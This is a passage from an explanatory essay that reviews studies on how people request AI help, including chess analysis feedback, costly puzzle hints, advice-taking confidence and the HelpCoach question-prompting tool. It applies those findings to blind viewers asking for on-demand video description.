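In an earlier experiment at the same school, the software sent students review problems based on their homework mistakes without being asked. The bottom third gained 0.67 standard deviations when the problems came with AI hints, while the top third didn't gain significantly. The bottom third had only 39 students, but the result fits the idea that people who make poor use of help on request may do better when it comes without their asking.

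More control also didn't make students feel more independent. Those who chose their own help scored lower than the control group on a questionnaire about taking charge of their learning, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in the bottom third. When the software chose the help, students showed no significant drop. This doesn't fit well with the principle that giving people control makes them feel in control, though the questionnaire covered learning in general, not the feedback system.

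The physics results don't contradict the chess results, because the two kinds of help were so different. The chess button gave the best move immediately. The physics feedback took a day and avoided giving solutions, so students couldn't use it to get out of working through a hard problem. The physics experiment compared who chose the kind of help, and both groups decided when to ask, so it provides little evidence about the timing of descriptions.

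### Making requests cheaper

The cost of asking, c in the formula, should affect how often people ask. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied it directly in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. People first worked alone, then had 20 minutes in which some of them could ask for help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object.

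A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. One group paid 0.1 points (1.5 cents) for each request and another paid 0.18 points (2.7 cents). People made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one, so a difference of about a cent may have halved the number of requests.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Wu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value below 0.10, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Judging by their figures, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, so a few people who asked constantly could have had a large effect on the averages.

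People with cheap help also improved least between the first and last phases, and people with no help improved most, but again the difference met only the looser standard. After Wu and colleagues accounted for people's starting ability and how much they worked alone, the number of requests didn't predict improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more. They may have been more determined to begin with, but the result is a reason not to judge people's requests by counting them.

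The designer of a video player can make requests take less of a viewer's time by shortening the descriptions, or more by adding a delay. Adding a delay won't reliably discourage wasteful requests, because viewers can't tell which ones those are. A viewer who hears nothing during an important silent scene will think a request there is probably a waste, so it will be among the first she stops making.

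### Confidence as a guide

People seem to decide whether to ask partly by how confident they feel. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then click a button to get advice from a GPT-4 model. Participants were more likely to request advice when they were more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves.

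This is a sensible way to choose if the confidence is accurate. In the formula, someone who trusts the AI has a high estimate of q, and someone who doubts herself thinks she probably has something to learn. But the researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who took its advice wrote more detailed plans, yet they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

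In a second experiment, the team randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. If confidence in the AI also leads people to ask, as the first experiment suggests, people could get into the habit of asking even if the advice is poor. Similarly, a viewer who has heard many fluent descriptions of a film might feel she has followed it well even if none of them mentioned the white cane.

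People can also prefer to ask for feedback when it helps them least. Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied about 52,000 players on a large online chess site that lets players have an AI analyse their games. Players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success than after a failure. Yet feedback on failures improved their later performance, and feedback on successes made it worse.

Cost and accuracy don't seem to explain this. According to *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a version of the same study, the site, Lichess, is free and uses Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, for its analysis. Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to win only 12 of 1,000 games against it. Perhaps players enjoy going over their wins. Players chose for themselves which games to analyse, so those who analysed their losses may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

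*Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame* (2005) found that novices restudied too little when left to themselves. They studied an endgame and could pick moves to study again. Those who had to pick at least two in each exercise did better during the learning phase than those who could pick as many or as few as they liked.

People may ask too rarely for help that takes effort to use, such as studying a move again, and too often for help that saves effort, such as pressing a button for the best move. A request for description is harder to classify because it saves a viewer from guessing what is on the screen, but she has to notice when to ask, stop the video and then resume following it.

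### Helping people ask

Software might be able to teach people who are poor at asking for help. According to *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), researchers who study tutoring software have long distinguished students who ask for too much help from those who avoid asking at all. Some tutoring programs already detect students who rush to the answer and give them feedback on how they use help.

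Jin and colleagues studied what students ask a chatbot as well as how often. They recorded 44 undergraduates using one while programming web pages. The researchers counted a question as good if the student named both the knowledge they were missing and the form of help they wanted, such as an example or a hint. Fewer than 25% of the questions included both, and 20% included neither. Students often overestimated how specific their questions were.

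HelpCoach is a chat window add-on that checks each question before the student sends it. If the question is too vague, HelpCoach asks the student to revise it with a template and suggests pieces of knowledge based on their code and the conversation so far. It stops doing this when students write specific questions on their own.

The team tested HelpCoach with 40 students who had all already had some training in asking questions. Those who used it wrote more specific questions (p = .001), even though the researchers counted only first drafts, written before any prompting to revise. They also remembered more a week later (p = .005). So adding prompts during a task seems to work better than training alone, at least for these students.

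A similar tool could help blind viewers ask about video. When a viewer asks "What's happening?" during a cooking lesson, software that has processed the frames could offer to describe either the presenter's hands or the text on the screen. The Be My AI users in *Say It My Way* mostly steered the app by asking questions, so help with asking them would suit how they already use it.

But HelpCoach starts working only after a student has begun to write a question, so although it improves what people ask, it doesn't help someone who doesn't realise there is anything to ask about.

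### A learner's need and a viewer's need

Education researchers have good reason to worry about people who ask too often. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, who did worse work on their own and gave up more often after only about ten minutes of AI help. Students are supposed to need less help over time, so something has gone wrong if they ask for more every week, as the chess students did.

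A blind viewer's need for description doesn't mean she has failed to learn something, because going without it won't make her able to see the screen, and nobody will test her later on watching films undescribed. If her requests rose from 5 to 11 per video over 12 weeks, we couldn't tell from the count alone whether she was asking too readily or had got better at noticing moments when the picture adds something.

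Suppose a blind student had joined the chess experiment. She would have needed a description of the board before she could start looking for a move. Asking where the black queen was would have given her what every sighted student got by looking, and she would still have had to struggle to find a move herself. Only asking for the best move, which would have ended that struggle, resembles what the other students did with the button.

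The same app can provide both kinds of help. A viewer who asks what the presenter's hands are doing gets information that sighted viewers already have. If she asks what to do next when her own dough falls apart, she is in much the same position as the chess students and may learn less about cooking by asking. Limiting requests for description to prevent that dependence would also take away her access to what sighted viewers can see.

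Remedies from education can backfire in description. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting the number of requests in a session. A chess position will still be there after 30 seconds, and the student may have solved it by then. A video viewer would either miss the moment or sit through a pause with nothing to work on. If her requests were limited, she would have to save them for scenes that sounded important, which would make judging when to ask even harder.

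People can misuse a request button even when they are motivated and know better, and this is the finding that best transfers to description. There, misuse wastes time and breaks up the video rather than reducing skill. A viewer who presses ten times a minute for fear of missing something may well know that she would enjoy the film more if she pressed less.

Measuring whether viewers ask at the right moments requires a different method from the one in the chess study. Describers could first mark the moments in a video when the picture adds something important, and researchers could then count how many of those moments viewers ask about. Cheema and colleagues reported how often people pressed, but not whether they pressed at moments that mattered.

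Suppose a video has 20 important moments, 12 with an audible cue and 8 without, and 40 moments when the picture adds nothing. A viewer asks for a description at 9 of the 12 audible moments, 1 of the 8 silent ones and 10 of the 40 unimportant ones. She judges sounds fairly well, since she asks at 75% of the important moments she can hear and only 25% of the unimportant ones, but she misses almost all the silent ones. Practice wouldn't help her much, but a system that described silent moments without being asked would. If she had asked at only 4 of the 12 audible moments, prompts like HelpCoach's or more time with the keys might be worth trying first.

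The describers' choices would be subjective, so researchers could check them after the video by playing the viewer a description of every marked moment and asking which ones she would have wanted.
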